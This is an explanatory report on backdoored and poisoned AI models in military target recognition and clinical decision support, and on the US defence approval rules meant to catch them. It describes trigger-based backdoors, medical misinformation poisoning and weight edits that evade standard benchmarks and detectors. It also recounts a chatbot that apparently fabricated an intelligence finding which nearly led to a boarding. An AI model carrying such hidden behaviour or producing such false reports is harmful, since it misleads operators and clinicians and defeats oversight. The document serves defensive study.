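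The published averages also combine results for several pairs of true and false labels. An approving official would want these results separately, because mistaking a tank for a lorry could decide whether anyone fires, whereas mistaking one tank for another may change nothing.

The attackers in this experiment wrote the trigger into image files. An enemy in the field would need an object that produces the right echo from different angles and distances. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zeng and others on how someone could build physical triggers for radar recognition. They also cite a 2023 paper by Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi on backdoors in remote-sensing data more generally, so researchers have attacked other kinds of overhead imagery as well as radar.

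#### How far this is from a fielded system

MSTAR dates from the 1990s and contains only a few thousand training images. Every image belongs to one of ten known types, so the test doesn't measure whether a classifier can identify an object as a civilian car, a decoy or a type absent from its training data. It also doesn't measure whether the classifier can find a vehicle in a wide landscape, track it or establish whose side it is on.

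Simmons-Edler and colleagues list systems already in use, including the American Project Maven, which supports command and targeting, and Russia's Lancet loitering munition, which reportedly has AI-based targeting and has been widely used in Ukraine. They describe the risk that a model trained in forests will misidentify vehicles in a desert. A backdoor's physical trigger would also have to work despite such changes in terrain, which might make the backdoor less reliable in the field than in the laboratory.

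But the gap is little reason for reassurance. Many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, so an attacker may be able to reach them through the public repositories described earlier. A fielded model trained on millions of pictures may not be much safer, since extra clean text did little to protect language models, though nobody has shown that the same holds for radar. Hou and colleagues showed that speckle and small data sets don't protect a classifier, but their experiment can't be used to estimate an attack success rate for any weapon.

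### A convoy of twelve vehicles

The two kinds of error lead to very different results when a classifier meets a group. Suppose twelve friendly vehicles pass a sensor, and the classifier ordinarily mistakes a friendly vehicle for a hostile one 3 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that it misreads all twelve is

0.03<sup>12</sup> ≈ 5.3 × 10<sup>−19</sup>,

or about 5 in 10<sup>19</sup>. If every vehicle carries a trigger that works 95 per cent of the time, the probability becomes

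0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.54.

A 95 per cent attack success rate is slightly below what Hou and colleagues measured with ordinary averaging. Their defence reduced the rate to roughly 10 per cent, which gives a third case.

| Cause of misreading | Chance per vehicle | At least one vehicle misread | All twelve misread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary error | 3% | 31% | 5 in 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Trigger, strong defence | 10% | 72% | 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> |
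| Trigger, no defence | 95% | Almost certain | 54% |

One wrong label in a convoy is thus fairly common even without an attacker, and the other eleven labels help the operator to correct it. An operator who sees eleven friendly lorries and one hostile tank driving in line will suspect the classifier. An undefended backdoor removes that check because the classifier then has about a 98 per cent chance of mislabelling at least ten of the twelve vehicles, and any correct label would look like the mistake.

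The figure of 5 in 10<sup>19</sup> is too low in practice, because ordinary errors aren't independent. A classifier tends to misread vehicles together when they are the same model, in the same snow and seen from the same angle. In the extreme case, where it gets all twelve right or all twelve wrong, the probability of misreading the whole convoy is 3 per cent, which is still only an eighteenth of the 54 per cent for the backdoor. The trigger's successes may also be linked, in which case the backdoor's figure could rise towards 95 per cent.

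An enemy also needs a way to get the trigger onto friendly vehicles. Hiding its own tanks is easier because it can paint them as it likes. To make a classifier identify a friendly convoy as hostile, the enemy would probably have to use something the convoy already carries, such as a recognition panel. Such a trigger would probably appear in the acceptance test if the testers use recent pictures of their own and allied vehicles with current markings. A test set assembled before the markings changed would miss it.

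### How a wrong identification reached a missile crew

On the night of 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot's classifier used programmed rules rather than learned weights, and nobody had tampered with it. The case is useful because an official inquiry traced the steps from a wrong label to the deaths. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings.

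The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Patriot system picked up the Tornado, which had just begun its descent. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, also descend towards their targets. The programmers had based the Patriot's criteria for identifying these missiles on the many available worldwide, rather than on those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's flight path met the criteria. The screen showed the Tornado to the crew as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

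IFF should have corrected the label, but the Tornado did not reply to the battery's coded signal. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could interrogate aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Instead, the battery treated the lack of a reply as further evidence that the object was hostile.

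People outside the crew might have identified the aircraft correctly, but the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would likely have helped the crew. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had covered little about recognising false alarms. They fired in accordance with their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

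Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The wrong label led to deaths only because the transponder was silent, a radio link was missing and there was little time to decide. A tampered classifier could produce the wrong label whenever its trigger appeared, but it would not disable a separate IFF system, so working IFF might have saved the Tornado from a backdoor attack too. Civilian cars carry no military transponder, so people watching a road need other independent evidence.

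Leaving the decision to human operators gave little protection because they had almost no other information to check the screen against. Adding a person to approve each shot helps only if that person has time and a separate source of information. The same condition applies when engineers design around a model they cannot fully trust.

Small Wars Journal contrasts 2003, when the failure lay in one Patriot battery's identification system, with today, when the same error would appear wherever forces ran the same AI model. The contrast is somewhat overstated, since the inquiry blamed generic criteria that other Patriot batteries may well have shared. The warning is still sound, because a shared model is a source of common-cause failure, and a backdoor would let the enemy choose when that failure occurs.

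### When the model writes the intelligence report

Language models enter the chain at a different place, where an analyst may ask one to summarise intercepted messages, reconcile reports or draft an assessment. A commander may then act on the text without seeing the sources. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, as a system for command, targeting and report synthesis. They place it at the demonstration stage, based on public information up to 2024.

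A tampered language model could leave out a report that a convoy is friendly, change "possibly" to "confirmed", or list the wrong cargo for a ship when a particular name appears. Each of these errors would read like normal prose. The altered models did something similar in a far simpler task when they reversed their verdict on a review if a symbol appeared. Eclypsium's Taiwan demonstration was closer to intelligence work.

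Testing a model that summarizes reports is harder than testing a vehicle classifier, because a stack of reports has many acceptable summaries while a picture of a tank has one right label. Testers must decide which omissions and changes count as errors before they can measure clean accuracy or attack success, and the most dangerous change may be a single word.

An incident from spring 2026 shows how far a false report can travel. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that during the war with Iran an intelligence report had circulated across the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells their story for CNN, the error travelled as follows:

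1. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest that had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the form of a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. The military planned for armed personnel to board the ship, and aircraft took off.

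Officials then realised that the claim was false. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had almost started a war. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

This evidence is weaker than that from the Tornado inquiry. All these accounts depend on CNN's unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii had issued a statement when Hindustan Times published its account. If the accounts are right, the third step deserves as much attention as the second. The standard format made a chatbot's guess look like an analyst's finding, and readers had little reason to doubt it unless the report disclosed how the analyst had produced it. Readers could have checked the summary against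 the original intercepts and the manifest if these had been sent with it.

Nobody has suggested that the chatbot had been tampered with, and Scripps News carried CNN's later description of it as an example of unreliability without tampering. The evidence that a tampered model could cause the same harm comes from experiments, not from a confirmed attack on a fielded identification system. A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Armed forces have good reasons to keep a successful attack secret, and a triggered answer looks like an ordinary mistake unless investigators still have the exact model file and the input that produced it.

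## Tracing a tampered model to harm in clinical decision support

Clinicians usually have more time than a missile crew, and more people see the patient before anything irreversible happens. The model takes in a scan, blood result or note and produces a finding, warning or recommendation. A clinician reads this and may order a drug, test or transfer, which other staff carry out. False reassurance is often more dangerous than a false alarm, because many of the later checks apply to orders. A pharmacist can stop a wrong prescription, but has nothing to review if a tampered model's output leads a doctor not to prescribe.

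### Image triage

Triage software examines scans as they arrive, flags the urgent ones and moves them to the front of the radiologist's queue. The most harmful error is failing to flag a scan that needs attention within minutes, such as one showing bleeding in the brain. If 40 scans are ahead of it and each takes six minutes to read, the patient waits four hours. The patient may even wait longer than they would without the software, because every flagged scan that arrives later moves ahead of theirs.

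The radiologist who eventually reads the scan will probably see the bleeding the same day. A doctor who has examined the patient may phone the radiology department sooner. But neither is likely to suspect tampering, since the software misses some cases even without it. If a hospital lets the software dismiss scans it classifies as normal without a human reading them, the first sign of an error may be the patient coming back sicker.

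An attacker may need very few pictures to plant such a fault. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, poisoned 1 per cent of a public training set of 4,708 chest X-rays, or about 47 pictures. The classifier then gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98.9 per cent of test pictures that carried the trigger, a bright square near one corner. Its accuracy on pictures without the trigger was 86.9 per cent, against 86.6 per cent without poisoning. The pictures were only 28 pixels wide, far too coarse for diagnosis, and a radiologist would notice a bright square on a real scan.

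Tamang also searched the training sets for the poisoned pictures. One established method found more than 99 per cent of the poisoned X-rays at every level of poisoning. But it flagged none in a set of everyday photographs, 10 per cent of which were poisoned, although the backdoor worked 97.2 per cent of the time. A hospital therefore can't assume that a detector that worked on other images will work on the hospital's own.

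In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied larger models trained on medical images and their captions. A hospital can adapt such a model by training a "prompt", a small set of extra numbers, while the main weights stay fixed. The team planted backdoors in prompts for four models, using six collections of chest X-rays and tissue slides, with only 32 training images for each diagnosis or tissue type. Attack success rates ranged from 82 to 100 per cent. Clean accuracy usually stayed close to that of an untampered prompt, though in one case it fell from 58.5 to 47.2 per cent.

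Because the backdoor was in the prompt, a fingerprint of the main weights would still have matched. The approved version therefore has to include the prompt. Hospitals may also download prompts that others have shared, so the team tested whether a backdoor would work in a different model. A backdoored prompt made for MedCLIP, an X-ray model, was almost as effective in BioMedCLIP, but backdoors made for BioMedCLIP lost much of their strength in MedCLIP. The team's repair method trains a replacement prompt on a small clean data set and pushes it away from the suspect one. It reduced attack success to 5 per cent in the best case and 67 per cent in the worst.

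These results confirm that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a medical image model with little data. They are weaker evidence about approved products, because some of the models were right only 35 to 60 per cent of the time even without an attack. The attacker also has to add the trigger to the patient's scan. Someone who can alter files in the hospital's image archive could falsify the scan itself and would hardly need a backdoor. A more worrying trigger would be something that certain scans already contain, such as the label printed by one make of scanner.

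### Deterioration and sepsis alerts

Alert software repeatedly estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from data such as heart rate, blood tests and sometimes nurses' notes. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who examines the patient and may order antibiotics, fluids or a move to intensive care. Sepsis can worsen within hours, so the most harmful error is a missed alert. Too many false alerts also do harm because staff start to ignore them, but staff would complain within days.

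A nurse on a routine round may still notice that the patient is confused or breathing fast. Many hospitals also use a simple score that adds fixed points for abnormal measurements, and tampering with the model would not change that score. The hospital loses this protection if it stops using the score after buying the software, or if nurses visit less often because they expect an alert.

Even if staff treat the patient in time, they may not discover that the model is at fault. Suppose a hospital has 200 sepsis cases a year, and its software normally flags 80 per cent of them and misses 40. A backdoor that suppresses the alert for one patient in twenty would affect ten of the 200, eight of whom would otherwise have been flagged, so the number of missed cases would rise to 48. Chance alone commonly moves that number by five or six in either direction, so one year's figures would give the hospital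 little reason to suspect a problem.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes BadCLM, an experiment on the related task of predicting which patients would die in hospital. The researchers fine-tuned four clinical language models on hospital records and showed that the models could be trained for this task with a backdoor in place. A live alert system is a harder target in one respect, because it recalculates the risk as new data arrive. A trigger that appeared in only one reading might delay the alert instead of preventing it.

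### Language models that answer clinical questions

A doctor might ask a language model for a dose, or whether a patient should have a particular test. If the answer leads to a prescription, ordering software may check the dose and look for dangerous drug combinations before a pharmacist and a nurse see the order. A tenfold overdose could kill quickly, but these checks have a good chance of catching it within hours. Believable advice to withhold a treatment is more likely to get through because it produces no order to check. The doctor's knowledge may then be the only safeguard until the patient gets worse. A patient who asks the model directly, as in Eclypsium's chest-pain demonstration, doesn't have that safeguard.

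#### Two early studies

In 2024, Han, Nebelung and colleagues altered the weights of finished models to insert false medical facts (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*). Some layers of a language model work a little like a lookup table. They turn a pattern of numbers that represents "maximum daily dose of paracetamol" into one that leads to "4,000 mg". The team changed one such layer, about 1.1 per cent of the weights, so that the same question led to a different answer.

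Researchers tested 1,025 false facts on four open models with 6 to 8 billion weights each. In one example, the altered model's output doubled the paracetamol limit to 8,000 mg, which could damage the liver. In another, its output described aspirin as safe for children recovering from flu, although aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and potentially fatal condition. The false facts persisted when the researchers reworded the questions. The models' general ability to predict text, a common measure of language performance, did not change.

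These edits needed no trigger, since anyone who asked about paracetamol would get the wrong dose. A tester who asked would get it too, but no test can cover everything a clinical model might be asked, so limiting the change to a narrow subject can hide it almost as well as a trigger. A test of 1,000 facts chosen at random from 50,000 relevant ones has a 2 per cent chance of including one particular altered fact.

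The team also planted 1,048 false statements related to questions from the American medical licensing exam. The altered model's answers differed from the original's only 36.0 per cent of the time, so a planted falsehood often did not change the answer to a related exam question. Han and colleagues caution that their controlled set of facts may not represent real clinical use, and that the results may not apply to models with more than 10 billion weights.

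Alber and colleagues, writing in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, simulated a poisoning attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the New York health system whose neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the research, the team replaced 0.001 per cent of the tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation written by AI. Models trained on the poisoned text were significantly more likely to produce harmful medical content, but the most popular open-source medical benchmarks did not distinguish them from clean models.

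Alber and colleagues measured the poison as a share of the training text. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more. If so, an attacker could need an even smaller share to poison a model trained on more text, though teaching false medicine may take more documents than teaching gibberish did.

#### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber's team also proposed a defence that checks a model's answers without examining its weights. It compares the model's statements with a knowledge graph of established relationships between medical terms, such as which drugs treat which diseases, and flags statements the graph does not support. In a simulation, the defence screened answers in near-real time and detected 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from poisoned models. According to NYU Langone, it works with any language model and runs on consumer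 hardware.

At that rate, the check would miss about one harmful answer in twelve. Its usefulness also depends on how often it flags sound answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned and the check wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 answers, it would catch 92 of the 100 poisoned ones but also flag 4,995 sound ones. With about 54 false alarms for each real detection, clinicians would soon stop reading the warnings.

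Checking a model's statements against a graph of general facts can also miss advice that is true in general but wrong for the patient. For example, the graph would support the statement that ibuprofen relieves pain even if the patient had failing kidneys. Nor does the check catch omissions, because it can only compare the graph with statements the model has made.

#### Poisoned advice about real patients

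Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested advice about individual patients rather than isolated facts. They fine-tuned models on summaries of 1,000 patients' hospital notes, paired with either sound or harmful answers, then asked the models for advice on 200 other patients. For each of two models, the table gives the percentage of those 200 patients who received each recommendation.

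| Recommendation | GPT-4o, sound training | GPT-4o, poisoned training | Llama-3.3 70B, sound training | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

A hospital would catch some of these more easily than others. The drug combination was ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, and ordering software would probably warn about the risk of bleeding. An unnecessary scan also produces an order, but the order comes with a plausible reason. The advice against vaccination produces no order, and the poisoned models had learned to justify it by citing the patient's condition.

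The study largely confirms that standard benchmarks miss this kind of tampering. Yang and colleagues compared poisoned and clean versions of GPT-4o on three medical question sets for each of the three tasks. In eight of the nine comparisons, the scores differed by less than 4 percentage points. In the ninth, the score dropped from 67.7 to 61.2 per cent, but one of the clean models scored 61.6 per cent on the same questions, so a tester who saw only the lower score would have no reason to suspect poisoning. The benchmarks missed the poisoning because they tested general medical knowledge. Asking the models for advice on a few dozen realistic patients would have exposed the fault, since it needed no trigger.

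The study's results also qualify the claim that a tiny amount of poison is enough, because harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share of the training examples rose. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only at around 75 per cent. That is only about 750 examples, but anyone who read a sample of the training set would find that most of the examples were harmful. Poisoning also tended to produce larger weight changes during fine-tuning. But Yang and colleagues point out that an inspector would need a clean model for comparison, and the direct edits described earlier show that small weight changes can also be effective.

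### Hospitals that train a model together

Hospitals can use federated learning to train a shared model without handing over patient records. Hou and colleagues' radar experiment simulated federated learning with ten participants, but medical groups are often smaller. The seven data sets in FLamby, a collection built from real medical data, each come from two to six institutions. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used three of them to test eight rules for combining the hospitals' weight changes. Its 54,214 training runs included attacks by each hospital in turn.

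Some protective rules can't work with so few hospitals. A rule called Krum selects the set of weight changes that lies closest to its neighbours. To withstand *f* malicious hospitals, it needs a total of

*n* ≥ 2*f* + 3,

which means at least five hospitals for a single attacker. Another rule, Bulyan, needs 4*f* + 3, or seven. The group that trained a heart-disease model had only four hospitals, so it could use neither.

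A weighted median can let one centre control the model even if nobody is attacking. For each model weight, it puts the centres' proposed values in order and picks the one at which half the training data lies on either side. A centre with more than half the data always supplies that value. In the skin-lesion group, one of the six centres held 53.4 per cent of the training images, so the other five have no influence under a weighted median.

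Malkani compared each attacked model with one trained without the attacking hospital, to separate the damage done by the attack from the loss of honest data. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, the attack itself lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 percentage points under rules that gave hospitals influence according to their data, and by 2.3 to 3.8 points under rules based on the number of hospitals. Under the latter rules, losing the centre's honest data lowered accuracy by another 7.5 to 10.4 points, which no rule for combining updates can restore.

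The rules that give every hospital an equal say also have a drawback, because they tend to discount the hospital whose changes look most unusual. In the heart-disease group this was the Swiss hospital, which held only 6 per cent of the data. In the other two groups, larger institutions tended to lose influence. A rule meant to stop an attacker may therefore make the model worse for an honest hospital whose patients differ from those at the other hospitals.

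Malkani tested general corruption, such as reversed labels and random noise, but not backdoors. A backdoor could leave these accuracy figures almost unchanged, so a small hospital group can't use the results to estimate how often one would succeed. The results do show that a defence that worked with dozens of equal participants may not work for such a group.

### Why a hospital could take months to notice

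*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) combines findings from 41 security studies with eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare systems. It estimates that detecting an attack would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years, though these figures are expert judgements rather than measured delays.

One reason is that a single vendor's model can serve many hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a compromised supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions, yet each might see only a few of the resulting errors. In the sepsis example, eight extra missed cases at one hospital looked like chance. Across 25 such hospitals, the backdoor would add 200 missed cases to an expected 1,000, far more than chance would explain, but someone would have to combine the hospitals' figures to see this. Abtahi and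 colleagues argue that privacy law makes hospitals reluctant to do such analysis, although the law does not generally forbid it.

Outcomes can also appear long after the model's answer. A tumour the software missed may not cause symptoms for months, and by then the hospital may have updated the model. For a tampered system that allocates transplant organs, Abtahi and colleagues estimate a delay of three to five years, because patients are relatively few and their survival takes years to measure.

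None of these studies reports a case in which a tampered model harmed a patient. Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. A real incident could go unrecognised because a hospital could easily mistake tampering for a more familiar problem. If errors began after a new scanner arrived, staff would probably blame drift. If a model missed early lung cancers mainly in one ethnic group, they might suspect that the training data included too few patients from that group.

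For decades, a standard formula for estimating kidney function included an adjustment for race, which delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until it was removed in 2022. The adjustment did not involve tampering, and it lasted that long even though anyone could read the formula. A fault in a model's weights would be harder to find. A hospital that mistook the fault for ordinary bias might ask the vendor to add more patients to the training data and retrain the model, which would leave any poisoned examples in place.

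## Finding what defence rules require

A US military identification model usually needs several approvals before a unit may use it. Different officials grant these approvals based on different evidence, and they could all approve a backdoored model without neglecting their duties.

| Approval | Main text | Main question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity authorisation | DoD Instruction 8510.01 (July 2022), with an AI guide (July 2025) | Is the risk from intruders acceptable? | Authorising official |
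| System safety | MIL-STD-882E (2012, amended 2023) | How severe and how likely is accidental harm? | Programme manager or a more senior acquisition official |
| Test and evaluation | DoD Instruction 5000.89 (November 2020) | Does the system work in realistic conditions? | Testers report to the officials who approve fielding |
| Autonomous weapon review | DoD Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | May this weapon enter development, and later service? | Three senior officials at each stage |

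The AI guide cites these versions of the two instructions and the directive. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a faster successor to the process in the first row. A programme office should therefore ask its authorising official which process applies.

### Cybersecurity authorisation

Instruction 8510.01 sets out the Risk Management Framework. A programme first rates the harm that would follow if someone stole the system's information, altered it or made it unavailable. That rating determines which security measures, called controls, the programme must consider. An assessor checks the controls, and the authorising official decides whether to sign an authorisation to operate.

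The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to apply this to AI. Authorisation goes to the system that runs the model, such as a cloud service or the computer in a vehicle, rather than to the model itself. The team assesses the model separately and adds the findings to the system's file, including the model's source, its training background, and its scan and test results.

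Adding a model to an authorised system typically needs no new authorisation. The official can require one, and the guide advises one if the risk has changed. But if a contractor retrains the classifier in an authorised drone and nobody thinks the risk has changed, the new weights may enter service under the existing authorisation.

The guide describes the threat well. It covers attackers who add training data, change labels or alter the learning process, and it warns that the resulting weakness may be hard to detect until a trigger activates it. Its recommended controls address several of the attack routes described earlier, though each control has a limit.

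| Route | Recommended control | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or public repository | Record provenance; check that the item is genuine and unaltered | Poison in the original publisher's own data |
| Stored file | Integrity checks | A change made before anyone recorded the reference fingerprint |
| Insider | Two people authorise each change | A bad file that neither person can interpret |
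| Memory | Protection against unauthorised code | Bit flips, which change data without running code in the victim's memory |

These controls are recommendations. Programmes choose the ones they consider appropriate and feasible, and each defence organisation sets its own risk tolerance. The Department of Defense concedes that there is no general answer to how much cybersecurity evidence is enough.

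Much of the scanning looks for catalogued software vulnerabilities, which will not include a backdoor that someone planted in one model's weights. If a scan finds a serious problem that the team cannot fix, the official can refuse authorisation or document the reasons for accepting the risk.

Authorising officials are also "not responsible for model performance", although they should take performance figures into account. This division makes sense for ordinary errors, since a cybersecurity official is a poor judge of whether a classifier can recognise tanks in snow. But it can miss a backdoor, which is a security problem that shows up only as bad performance. An official may correctly conclude that the computer is secure even though the model on it has been compromised.

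The department encourages organisations to reuse each other's evidence, which it calls reciprocity. An organisation that reuses evidence should check that the evidence fits its own use. But if it doesn't repeat the tests, it also accepts whatever the original testers missed, and the same backdoor can get into both organisations' systems.

### System safety

MIL-STD-882E covers mishaps, which it defines as events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. An enemy who activates a backdoor intends the harm, so a safety team could reasonably leave tampering to the cybersecurity team. The standard has no rules specific to training data or learned weights.

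It sorts severity into four categories. "Catastrophic" includes any death, "critical" includes permanent partial disability, "marginal" includes an injury that causes someone to miss a day of work, and "negligible" covers anything less. Engineers combine severity with a probability level to get the risk. The figures below are the standard's suggested values for the life of one item.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
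|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The programme manager can accept a medium or low risk. A serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and a high risk goes to the acquisition chief of the military department.

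A backdoor that makes a classifier label friendly vehicles hostile could have catastrophic results. If the team assumed that the backdoor's trigger would appear only by chance, it might rate the mishap improbable and the risk medium, which the programme manager could accept. If it assumed that an enemy would use the trigger, it could rate the same mishap frequent and the risk high, and someone else would have to accept it.

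For software, the standard replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware. If an autonomous function could kill someone, engineers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and then test it in depth. If the software only gives an operator information, they may be able to skip the analysis of design and code. The lower rating relies on the operator to catch errors, but the Patriot crew in 2003 had almost nothing to check the screen against. Before giving an advisory model the lower rating, a safety team should therefore ask what independent information the operator will have.

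### Testing, and the review of autonomous weapons

Developmental testers check whether a system meets its specification. Operational testers then have troops use it under realistic conditions, and for major programmes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees their work. The AI guide recommends testing in an environment that includes an opponent. It also calls for retesting the model whenever engineers fix a problem in the computer that runs it, because the fix may change the model's behaviour.

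A red team, which imitates an attacker, may break into the computer network without examining the model's weights unless the test plan requires it. Field trials will not expose a pattern that the enemy intends to paint on its own tanks.

Directive 3000.09 adds a review for weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that the design includes cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms suited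 to the consequences of interference.

This is the most senior level at which tampering is considered, but many identification models never reach it because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Software in an exempt weapon can still find, identify and rank possible targets before the operator chooses, so a backdoor in that software could determine what the operator sees.

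### What Congress ordered

Congress addressed tampering directly in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which covers the Department of Defense's own conduct, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover model tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious model files, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Secretary also had to review existing practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026.

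U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers data poisoning, insider threats and tampering, and directs the Secretary to write the resulting duties for contractors into procurement rules. It applies to weights, training data and the software that evaluates a model's trustworthiness. Including the evaluation software is sensible, because someone who controls it can make a bad model pass.

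The framework has to give priority to the most capable AI systems. A vehicle classifier is small and simple by comparison, so it could rank low even though soldiers may fire on its output. But the section also requires protection in proportion to the national security risk if someone stole or tampered with the technology. A programme office could use that wording to argue for strong protection of a small model.

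Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. The department only had to give Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026.

Section 1533 establishes a team to assess AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the team's task is to develop a department-wide framework with performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and checks against the department's ethical principles. The framework could close the gap between cybersecurity officials and performance testers if the test procedures include a search for hidden behaviour.

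Two other provisions matter for tampering. Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers. This ban excludes some suppliers but does not show that the remaining models are sound. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states.

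Sections 1512 and 1513 require reports to congressional committees but don't require the department to publish them, so the lack of a public copy wouldn't prove that the department missed a deadline. Anyone preparing an approval in late 2026 needs to get the current policy from the department, because the July 2025 guide predates the act.

#### The suspended certification

Section 1513 requires the department to build the new framework on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information on their own networks. Its first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on contractors assessing themselves. The second phase, which would require many of them to pass an independent assessment, was due a year later but was put on hold in July 2026.

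An approving official should therefore not assume that an outsider has checked a supplier's network. An independent assessment might reveal that intruders could reach a contractor's training servers. Its value would be limited, though, because CMMC does not examine models, and a certified company could still buy poisoned data. Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC itself began with a provision in the 2020 act and took years to come into effect, so contractors' duties under section 1513 could be years away too.

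### What ten AI projects reported

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, on 14 October 2026. According to the review, the programme grew from ethical principles adopted in 2020. A 2021 memorandum added six tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the programme, while the armed services and defence agencies carry out most of it.

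GAO surveyed ten of these organisations and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the answers, which GAO collected between June and August 2025:

| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
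| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Did any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

The three "did not know" answers matter most for tampering. If nobody monitors a model's outputs, a unit may notice a backdoor only after several harmful errors, if at all. It is also surprising that four military AI projects had no identified risks, though GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Czyz also stressed that the tenets come from a memorandum, not binding department instructions, so a project that ignored them did not necessarily break a rule.

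The survey's ten projects cannot represent the whole department. According to GAO, the department had 378 reported AI uses in February 2026, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. The survey also relied on officials' accounts of their projects and did not test the models.

Staff shortages may explain some of the answers. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the responsible division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete in April. The council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the shortages, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

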